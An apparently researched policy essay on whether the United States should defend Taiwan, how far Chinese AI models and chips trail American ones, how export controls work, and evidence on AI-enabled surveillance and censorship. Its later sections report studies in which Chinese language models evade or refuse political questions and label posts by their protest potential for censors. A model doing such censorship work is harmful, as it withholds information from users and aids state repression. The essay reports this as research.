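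In *Annexation of Taiwan*, Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson (2024) describe what the United States would lose if China took Taiwan. The island lies in the middle of the "first island chain", which runs from the Kuril Islands through Japan and the Philippines to Indonesia and separates China's coast from the open Pacific. Holding Taiwan would give China's navy ports on the deep water to the east, close to the routes that carry most of Japan's and South Korea's trade. China could then put pressure on Japan without invading, by using live-fire exercises and temporary exclusion zones along those routes to raise shipping costs and frighten off shippers. The Philippines would be even more exposed, because its northern island of Itbayat is only 100 miles from Taiwan.

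Collins and Erickson also think that replacing Taiwan's chip factories would take the world at least two or three years, and more realistically five. They and Turpin both value the island's democracy, partly because it shows Chinese citizens that people of Chinese heritage can prosper under a multiparty system.

Collins and Erickson argue that allies judge American credibility by how the United States behaves in cases like their own. Japan and the Philippines also face Chinese pressure at sea, so they would take the abandonment of Taiwan as a sign that they might be abandoned too, even though Taiwan has no defense treaty with the United States. Collins and Erickson expect Southeast Asian countries to give in to China first, because they are close to it and militarily weak. The Philippines might even renounce its American alliance. Japan, South Korea, Australia and a diminished United States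 would form a loose bloc against China, in which each member would be tempted to leave the burden to the others.

In the worst case, these alliances would fail too, and most of the world's advanced chip production would be destroyed or under Beijing's influence. The United States would become an embattled "Fortress America", short of chips and shut out of much of Asia's trade. Collins and Erickson think the lost trade could equal US trade with Canada and Mexico combined, and that a later war with China would be quite possible.

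This argument is weakest where it extends from Taiwan to the treaty allies. Collins and Erickson themselves expect the United States to intervene if China attacked Japan or South Korea, even if Washington had failed to defend Taiwan. They also think China is unlikely to attack either country directly, though it might attack their outlying islands. If Beijing shared these expectations, the core of the American guarantee would survive. Their case is stronger on Southeast Asia and on harassment at sea, where China could gain a great deal without testing a US defense treaty.

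### The case for staying out

In a paper for Brookings, Kavanagh (2026) proposes replacing strategic ambiguity with an explicit policy of nonintervention. The United States would not send forces to fight for Taiwan, though it might provide intelligence and logistical support if it could avoid being drawn into the fighting.

She estimates that a war would probably kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people on each side. Both countries could lose dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft, the global economic cost could reach tens of trillions of dollars, and either side might use nuclear weapons. Much of this would be true even if the United States won. She doubts that higher US military spending would solve the problem, because the budget is already about $1 trillion and China could respond to any increase with one of its own.

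Her plan would change where American forces are and what they are for:

- Most US troops and equipment would leave Okinawa for northern Japan, Guam and other places farther from China. Soldiers on Luzon, in the northern Philippines, would move elsewhere in the country, and about 500 military trainers would leave Taiwan.
- Washington would give Japan and the Philippines priority for weapons and joint exercises. It would keep selling arms to Taiwan, and could restrict sales to those that help a small force hold off a larger one.
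- It would speed up chip production at home and stockpile older chips as a fallback.
- It would seek a bargain with Beijing, such as fewer exercises around Taiwan in return for removing American intermediate-range missiles from Japan and the Philippines.

The troop movements matter most to her argument. China might begin a war by striking the bases on Okinawa, and American deaths there or on Taiwan could pull the United States into the war regardless of what its president had intended. She would prefer to give Taiwan time to arm, but thinks a gradual withdrawal may be impossible. In that case, the United States would move its forces first and announce the policy afterwards. She also suggests reaffirming that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, as Trump reportedly did in Shenzhen.

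Kavanagh considers Taiwan useful to the United States but not vital. She cites Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, who told the Senate that the island was "very important" but not an "existential" interest. Requiring an existential interest is too strict a test. The United States would probably survive losing any ally in Asia, so the same test would rule out defending Japan.

Her better argument is that China would gain less from Taiwan than people fear. American sensors could still detect at least some submarines based on the island's east coast, and China will soon have quieter ones whether or not it takes Taiwan. Missiles and radars on Taiwan's mountains would add little to what Chinese satellites can already do. Some analysts also think China would have to control the sea and air far into the Pacific before it could take Taiwan, so the conquest would not be what gave it that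 control. American forces that had stayed out of the war would still be intact, and American ships could reach East Asian ports by other routes.

She acknowledges that Taiwan might not be able to defend itself, and she would accept a Chinese takeover, even by force, rather than have the United States intervene. She also acknowledges that a desperate government in Taipei might seek nuclear weapons, which would almost guarantee a Chinese strike, or that Beijing might attack quickly while it had the chance. She thinks American withdrawal should instead make Beijing more patient, but concedes that it is hard to say whether withdrawal would make war more or less likely.

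Thompson (2025), in *Chinese Reluctance to Invade Taiwan and its Policy Implications*, also wants to avoid a war but, unlike her, would keep ambiguity. He would warn Beijing of severe consequences short of war and make clear to Taipei that American support has limits. Those who would defend the island often cite the crises of 1954–55 and 1958, when, according to Collins and Erickson, President Eisenhower's firmness deterred China. Thompson replies that China had no navy capable of taking Taiwan at the time, and that its regular shelling of Taiwan's outlying islands stopped only in 1979, after the United States recognised Beijing and ended the defence treaty. But by then Beijing also wanted American help against the Soviet Union, which could explain its restraint just as well. China now has the world's largest navy, so neither reading is much of a guide to what it would do today.

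### Can the allies defend themselves?

Kavanagh would keep the treaty alliances. Other advocates of retrenchment would reduce those commitments too, because they think rich allies spend too little on defence when American taxpayers make up the difference. The political scientist Barry Posen, who made this case in his 2014 book *Restraint*, adds that an American guarantee can encourage allies to take risks they would otherwise avoid. On this view, two oceans and a large nuclear arsenal protect the United States well enough that it could leave countries in danger to provide most of their own defence.

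The argument is strong in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. Collins and Erickson put Russia's output at only 10 to 15% of its European competitors' output, and South Korea's economy is roughly 60 times the size of North Korea's. The argument is much weaker for China, whose economy in 2021 was about 1.1 times the size of all the others in its region combined. Collins and Erickson distrust China's official figures, but even with a 25% reduction, its economy would be about 0.8 times the size of the others combined, and those countries would have to act together to use their advantage.

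The naval figures are more lopsided. At the end of 2023 China's surface fleet had 4,192 vertical launch cells, the tubes from which modern warships fire most of their larger missiles. Japan had 888. The United States had 8,714, though it spreads its fleet across the world.

China's neighbours would not need to match its fleet to stop an invasion. Kavanagh thinks that crossing the sea to conquer Japan, South Korea or the Philippines would be exceedingly difficult, and that Japan and South Korea are more likely to arm themselves "to the teeth" than to submit. Missiles, mines and drones could inflict heavy losses on a landing force. However, these weapons would do less to protect merchant ships hundreds of miles from shore, and Japan and South Korea import most of their energy by sea. The cheapest substitute for an American guarantee might be to acquire their own nuclear weapons, an outcome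 that Collins and Erickson count among the worst consequences of losing Taiwan.

Participants in the Brookings workshops raised another objection, that retrenchment has no obvious stopping point. If Taiwan is not worth the risk of war with a nuclear-armed China, it is hard to see why a small Philippine island would be. Kavanagh could reply that the treaties set the stopping point, and that the allies are easier to defend than Taiwan because they are farther from China. But her plan moves American forces away from the parts of Japan and the Philippines closest to Taiwan, where China's neighbours would first look for signs of further withdrawal.

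### Deterring a war and fighting one

Collins and Erickson mostly describe the harm from losing Taiwan, while Kavanagh emphasises the harm from fighting for it. If China had already attacked, a US president would have to compare the two. Before an attack, the United States might avoid both by convincing Beijing that it would fight.

Suppose, for illustration, that over ten years China has a 5% chance of attacking Taiwan if the United States is committed to defending it and a 15% chance if it is not, and that an attack on an undefended Taiwan would succeed. The commitment is then worth keeping only if a war would be less than three times as bad as losing Taiwan. If the commitment reduced the chance of attack only to 10%, a war would have to be less than one and a half times as bad. If it did not reduce the chance at all, a war would have to be less bad than losing Taiwan, which is unlikely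 because a war would probably wreck Taiwan's chip industry too.

The case for defending Taiwan therefore depends heavily on whether the commitment deters China. Turpin thinks ambiguity has become dangerous because Chinese leaders may mistake it for a lack of will. He wants a clearer promise, larger American forces in the region and joint planning with Taiwan. Another Brookings paper (2026), by the Asia specialist David Sacks, examines a strategy of "denial", which relies on large numbers of cheap, mobile weapons that are hard to destroy. Sacks thinks that, if carried out well, this strategy could make an attack unlikely to succeed, or ruinous for China even if it did.

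These weapons do little against pressure short of war, such as China's near-daily flights and patrols around the island. Collins and Erickson expect China to try this kind of coercion before a full invasion. A president who would fight to stop a landing might not start a war over customs inspections, so a promise to defend Taiwan may be least effective at deterring the actions China is most likely to take.

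According to Brookings, however, polls consistently show that Taiwanese support for higher defence spending, longer conscription and armed resistance depends on the belief that the United States would intervene. This counts against Kavanagh's hope that withdrawal would make Taiwan take its own defence more seriously, but it does not refute her proposal, because she would also accept a political settlement between Taipei and Beijing.

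Most workshop participants thought the worst course would be "unmanaged retrenchment", in which American support fades without the investments that might make up for it. Trump's use of Taiwan's arms package as a bargaining chip looks closer to this than to Kavanagh's plan. Brookings admits, however, that the workshops treated nuclear escalation as a background assumption and did not analyse it closely, which leaves a gap in the mainstream case because escalation is one of Kavanagh's main reasons for staying out.

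### What advanced AI would change

Kavanagh and Turpin say little about AI, but Collins and Erickson discuss the chips it needs. They expect export controls to collapse if China gains control of TSMC with its factories intact, because the United States and its allies would be reluctant to cut off a supplier they could not replace. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei could then get the advanced chips that the controls now deny them. They add that the effects of computing power compound, since faster computers help to build still faster ones. Brookings' *America's narrative on Taiwan needs an update* (2026), as summarised by ThinkTankWeekly, similarly describes Taiwan's hardware as the irreplaceable backbone of America's AI ambitions.

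If Amodei is right that chips are the main thing holding China back, losing Taiwan would be much worse than Kavanagh assumes. In the example above, doubling the harm from losing Taiwan would justify the commitment even if a war were up to six times as bad as today's estimate of that loss. But this is a stronger reason to deter a war than to fight one, because the factories might be destroyed even if the United States won.

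Kavanagh's proposal also depends on how quickly AI shifts power. She cites an industry estimate that the United States could make about 30% of the most advanced chips by 2032. That may be soon enough if the shift takes decades, as Ding and Narayanan expect. But if the next few years are decisive, her policy would withdraw American protection while American AI still depended on Taiwan. She relies on China's own need for TSMC to discourage an attack in the meantime.

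AI could also make the war itself harder for the United States. Fearon guesses that AI will generally favour defenders. Turpin, without singling out AI, sees a similar advantage for defenders in recent wars and counts it as a reason to protect Taiwan. That advantage could also support Kavanagh's position, because the sensors that expose a Chinese landing fleet would also expose American ships coming to break a blockade. Taiwan might become better able to hold out alone but harder to rescue.

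If compute determines national power, the alliances also matter because they help the United States limit China's access to chips. Export controls work only because companies such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Shin-Etsu in Japan comply with them. Collins and Erickson think these companies would currently rather lose Chinese customers than defy Washington, but that this could change if the United States failed to keep the routes to Taiwan open. A withdrawal meant to save money on ships and bases could therefore weaken US control over the chip supply, even if no ally was attacked.

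The wider case for retrenchment assumes that oceans and nuclear weapons will keep the United States safe whatever happens in Asia. That assumption holds if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AI, and Taiwan could then fall to China without putting US territory in much greater danger. Aschenbrenner, however, argues that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. If he is right, moving troops from Okinawa to Guam would not protect anyone, and keeping advanced chips from China would matter far more than where American forces are based.

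## How far Chinese AI trails American AI

How much it matters to keep chips from China depends partly on how far behind China already is. Its best models trail America's by several months, but its leading chipmaker produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese models are this close partly because Chinese companies still find ways to buy, rent, smuggle and copy American technology.

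### Models

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Hong, a reporter for South Korea's Digital Today, the tests included nine benchmarks in five areas, and V4 Pro scored at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, eight months before V4. Researchers usually calculate the lag in much this way, by combining many test scores into one measure, finding the first American model that did as well as the Chinese one, and counting the months between the two releases.

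Other estimates are similar. At the start of 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. Daniel Remler writes in *Red Lines* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that Zhipu's GLM-5 scored just behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding benchmarks. Both American models were less than three months old at the time. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, so popular benchmarks may make the gap look smaller than it is.

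A lag in months measures how long ago American labs reached the current Chinese level, which doesn't tell us how long Chinese labs will take to reach the current American one. The same lag also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a model eight months behind can complete tasks a quarter as long as the leading model can. If it doubles every two months, the fraction is one-sixteenth.

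The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is an imperfect measure of China's lag, though people often use it that way because Chinese companies make most of the best ones. If a Chinese company kept its strongest model private, the open-weight lag would overstate China's. The open-weight lag would also shrink, without any progress in China, if an American company released the best open model. American labs also keep some of their models private for months, and comparisons of public releases don't account for this delay.

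Remler thinks it is a mistake to focus on relative rankings, because a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous whether or not an American one is better. He counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, but by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models. His point applies to Taiwan, where China would need AI good enough for particular military tasks, not necessarily the best in the world.

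### Chips

The gap in chips is much wider. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the important figure is total computing power, the quality of the chips multiplied by their quantity. Epoch AI has estimated both for 2026, using Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, as the unit.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
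| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average power per chip, in H100s | about 0.6 | about 3.9 |
| Total, in H100s | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is six to seven times as powerful, so it produces roughly 25 times as much computing power. Other estimates are similar in scale. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), puts Huawei's output of computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, David Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2% as much computing power as the United States.

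Comparing Huawei with Nvidia gives only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. Nvidia sells to many countries, and Google and Amazon also design AI chips. China has other chipmakers too. Huawei's smaller rival Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, a third of Huawei's number. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* warned that too many faulty chips could keep the company from reaching that goal, and TrendForce reported that Cambricon's next model was still in testing and that factory capacity was short.

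Chapter 8 of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, examines China's chip industry. UA.News' *US Commission* (2026), which relays CNBC's account, lists logic chips, memory, chipmaking equipment and software as constraints that China has not overcome.

**Logic chips** do the calculations. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026), an investor's commentary, cites a CNAS estimate that 26% of SMIC's chips of this class work, compared with 90% of TSMC's. At those rates, SMIC would have to process about 3.5 times as much silicon as TSMC for each working chip of the same size.

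**Memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Epoch AI considers this the tightest limit on Huawei today. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in its 2026 estimate use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the total use a slower type, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. But Chinese production is growing fast, and Nvidia's advantage over Huawei's domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory could shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

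**Equipment.** SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese replacements will arrive before 2030.

**Software.** Developers have spent years building on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed, and went back to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since optimised V4 to run on Huawei's chips, but running a finished model is easier than training one, so this is only partial progress.

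In its account of the commission's report, Syria's state news agency, SANA, lists South Korea's memory-chip makers, Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch machines that print chips among the advantages the United States and its partners still hold.

Annual production also differs from the stock of chips already in use. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the US share of the world's installed AI computing power at more than 70%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, gave the United States about 75% and China about 15% as of March 2025. Their data covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and would not include any secret Chinese clusters.

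### Why the models are closer than the chips

China has not fallen years behind in models despite having so few good chips, partly because matching a known result takes less computing power than achieving it first. If better algorithms make computing three times as effective each year, a lab eight months behind needs only about half the computing power that the leader used. Chinese labs also have Nvidia chips that they bought before the rules tightened. And American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, which does not directly improve their next model.

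China's shortage of computing power may therefore limit how much work its best model can do more than it limits the model's quality. With the shares that Pilz and colleagues found, the United States could run about five times as many copies of an equally good model. If the United States could run Amodei's imagined country of 100 million geniuses, China could run one of 20 million.

### How China gets American computing power

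The US Commerce Department introduced broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. A year later it added a limit on a chip's performance relative to its size, to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a banned one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and blacklisted over 140 more organisations. Samsung had time to ship seven million stacks of memory to China between the announcement of the memory restrictions and their start, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*.

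Policy became less consistent under Trump. In 2025 his administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, and then allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue. Beijing responded by telling Chinese cloud companies to stop buying it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* (2025). In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much more powerful. CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so those chips would have provided more than three times as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026. Nvidia does not seem to have sold that many. Its chief executive said in 2026 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen to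 zero, and late that year Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) described a halt in shipments of the H200's chip family.

Chip smuggling continues. A Reuters review found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips, according to the news site Arab48. At about $40,000 each, $3 billion would buy 75,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or little more than 1% of what Nvidia will make in 2026. Reuters counted only the projects it found, but smuggling would have to be many times larger to close the gap.

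Renting chips was easier because it was largely legal. Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer.

The department's rule of 16 November 2026 changes this. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that the centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts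 serving such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence too.

The limit is far too low for frontier training, so it should make it difficult to train a leading model on rented hardware. It may do less to stop companies from running finished models, because they can spread that work over small, separate data centres. The rule may also be challenged in court. WilmerHale notes that the department had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act alone. The rule also loosens one restriction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that it formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced, and with it a control on exporting the weights of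 advanced models.

Chinese labs can also benefit indirectly from American chips by distilling American models. Arab48, citing Reuters, reports that they have adopted more sophisticated ways of doing this. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation offers only limited improvement and does not fully explain China's progress, since Chinese labs have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. Distillation can shorten a lag, but a lab that depends on it has to wait for its rival to release a model worth copying.

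### Electricity and engineers

China has more room to expand its power supply. Heffernan writes that it added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and he cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Abundant electricity lets Huawei connect many weaker chips, even though they use more energy for the same work. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack has 72.

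But electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. By Heffernan's own estimate, all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. Chips are the main constraint on American companies too, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). China's advantage in power would matter more if American data centres ran short of electricity before China's factories caught up in making chips.

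China can already draw on the strength of its engineers. Brookings reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Many Chinese researchers work in the United States, so the figure partly reflects American strength, and Washington could lose these researchers by making them unwelcome. Researchers in China have good reason to learn to do more with fewer chips.

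### Do export controls preserve the lead?

Supporters of the controls rely mainly on the figures for chips. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. CFR argues that China's shortage will grow more acute as its demand for computing rises.

Critics reply that the controls created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (RealClearMarkets, October 2025) argued that sanctions had forced Beijing to finance its own alternative, and forecast that Huawei would make five million chips in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is less than a third of that. Still, Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion, helped by orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which might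 otherwise have bought more from Nvidia.

Both sides can be right. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia in 2030 but would produce roughly 14 to 20 times as much as in 2026. That output could be enough for many military uses.

It is harder to show that the controls caused China's push for self-sufficiency. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance* reports that American pressure led many in China to call for AI that sanctions could not disrupt, while earlier official documents had called for international cooperation. But China had planned to become self-sufficient in chips since the mid-2010s, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 even when Washington allowed them. This suggests that selling China more chips now would not make it stop developing its own.

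The controls also do little to limit the gains China could make by using AI widely. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Commission, describes how cheap, open Chinese models attract users, whose use leads to improvements that attract more users. Developers had already built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Companies can run many of these without a frontier-scale computing cluster.

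Huawei's production in 2027 will be a good test of the controls, because by then the company should have used up its foreign memory. If production keeps growing rapidly on Chinese memory, the critics will have been right about how fast China could adapt. If it falls towards the 1% of Nvidia's output that Epoch AI expects from Chinese memory alone, the controls are working as intended. Another useful sign would be Chinese labs choosing domestic chips to train their best models when Nvidia's were available. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that the labs would keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

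The lag in Chinese models is a test of whether a lead in chips matters as much as supporters think. Global Times cites a CNBC report that tighter limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027. If the gap stays at seven or eight months while the American advantage in computing grows, the controls are doing little to hold back China's best models. They might still limit how many people and machines can use those models, which would show up as rationing, higher prices and long waits for computing time in China.

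## Whether AI strengthens authoritarian governments

A shortage of advanced chips makes it hard to train frontier models, but recognising faces takes much less computing power. Chinese police bought facial recognition in bulk for years before the US chip controls of 2022, so there is already some evidence of what AI does for an authoritarian state. That evidence is relevant to the common claim that AI suits dictatorships better than democracies. The claim has two parts: AI helps rulers control people, and that control produces data that improve the AI.

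### Facial recognition and protest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested both halves in China. They used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between security agencies, mostly police, and facial-recognition companies. One, with a city police force in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

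The agencies bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

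It is harder to tell whether the AI worked. Police buy most of it where they expect unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less AI could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but not how much AI the police already own. They used an algorithm to find which combinations of 18 weather measures and same-day unrest elsewhere in China best predicted local unrest. One of the best predictors was thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere. They then compared how much unrest prefectures with more and less AI had in the same kind of weather.

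In prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI, the effect of weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. The effect was about half as large where police had also bought cameras, though cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had no clear effect, so the result for police AI probably does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

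The true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. In quarters with average weather, more AI made almost no difference. Unlike the weather, the police's AI purchases were not random, so something else the same forces had acquired, such as more informants, could explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

### What surveillance does for AI companies

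The second half of the claim is that repression helps facial-recognition companies. Beraja and colleagues looked at firms whose first government contract came from a security agency just after a quarter of above-average unrest. Over the next two years, these firms released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost 50%, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. A likely reason is that police contracts give companies data, such as video from street cameras, that they can also use to develop products for shops. The researchers found no sign that other facial-recognition companies lost out.

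Some of this benefit might come from having any government customer. Firms whose first contract came from a security agency still released seven to ten more products than firms that started with another public body in a place with similar unrest. After adjusting for company size and contract value, the difference fell to about four, and in one of two versions of the test it could have been due to chance. Beraja and colleagues think this adjustment goes too far, because money is one way the contracts help firms. But democracies can also place large orders, and the paper mentions DARPA, the Pentagon agency whose research led to the internet.

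The results also may not apply to other kinds of AI. Chinese companies took the top four places in an American government test of facial-recognition accuracy, yet Chinese language models trail American ones by months. Language models learn mainly from text and code, which street cameras do not provide. The study could not show whether the boom in facial recognition drew money and engineers away from other fields.

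### Who buys surveillance AI

*AI-tocracy* covers only China, so it cannot show whether AI suits autocracies better than democracies. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question more directly. It covers 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, collected from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The averages below are for the 100 largest economies.

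| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals to buy surveillance AI as less democratic countries, partly because they are richer. After the researchers allowed for wealth and for purchases of other advanced technologies, the less democratic countries were more likely to buy surveillance AI from any given exporter, but only by about three percentage points. The gap was about 22 points for Chinese sales, and there was none for American sales. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the difference. Microsoft, IBM and Google have restricted such sales, but the pattern existed before the first of their bans in 2018.

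Less democratic governments also tended to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, they were seven to ten percentage points more likely to make a deal. There was no such pattern among mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

The study provides much weaker evidence that the technology keeps autocrats in power. Elections became less free and fair in the less democratic countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. But elections deteriorated about as much where governments bought American systems during unrest, although that estimate is less certain. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control.

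They also found that only one of 21 heavy importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 lighter importers. If those six transitions had been spread at random among the 44 countries, the heavy importers would have had one or none about 11% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Language models and censorship

Chatbots could have weakened Chinese censorship by answering questions that search engines block. But companies must register their AI services with the state before launching them, and 611 services had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

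In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60% of the time and the others at most 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that it reflects political control more than weaker technology. The researchers compiled the questions in June 2023 and included models as old as GPT-3.5, so the exact rates may be out of date.

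This censorship seems to affect users little outside politics. In tests on a wide range of social issues between July and September 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5 to 2.7% of the time, compared with 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on Chinese subjects, such as the persecution of intellectuals.

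Censorship by AI models can be hard to notice. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models and found that 23% of their political answers in Chinese were evasive, for example by sending the user to official channels. In English, 2% were evasive, and models that would not help usually said so. A test that counts only open refusals would miss much of the censorship that Chinese users encounter.

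The same study offers some evidence that language models could do a censor's work. Research on Chinese social media has found that censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that might lead to collective action. When asked to label texts by their potential for collective action, three of the four models complied. They labelled political criticism that did not call for action as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time and recognised non-political organising every time. Real posts, with their sarcasm and code words, would probably be harder to label.

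Some models made outside China also have political limits. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Russian models very often refused to answer questions about political figures when asked in Russian. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), researchers in Australia gave ten commercial models the same political requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and five with more permissive ones. According to Fortune (2026), American models sometimes acted as if the restrictive countries' rules applied to users elsewhere. A government may therefore be able to limit what foreign chatbots write about it without controlling the companies that make them.

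### Policing and influence abroad

There is less evidence on how governments use language models in policing and propaganda, and much of it comes from AI companies. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. The request doesn't show that anyone built the system.

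In a June 2025 report, OpenAI described a Chinese propaganda operation that had used its models to write social media comments, some of them attacking a Taiwanese video game about resisting the Communist Party. Most of the influence operations in the report reached few real people. AI makes such comments cheaper to produce, but it's much less clear that they persuade anyone. OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own models, and a careful Chinese government would use a Chinese model.

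### The problem of false data

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in Foreign Affairs, that AI could mislead dictators as much as it helps them. Democratic governments learn about their mistakes from elections and a free press. A ruler who punishes bad news learns less this way. AI seems to offer a substitute because it can infer what people want from what they write and do, but fear distorts this data, since citizens hide their opinions and officials inflate their results. The AI's output then suggests that the ruler's policies are working, so he continues them, and the next round of data is no better. The essay also argues that AI harms democracies, mainly by deepening political divisions.

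Better technology does not necessarily stop local officials from withholding information from the central government. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report infections directly to Beijing. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials kept hospitals from entering cases in it.

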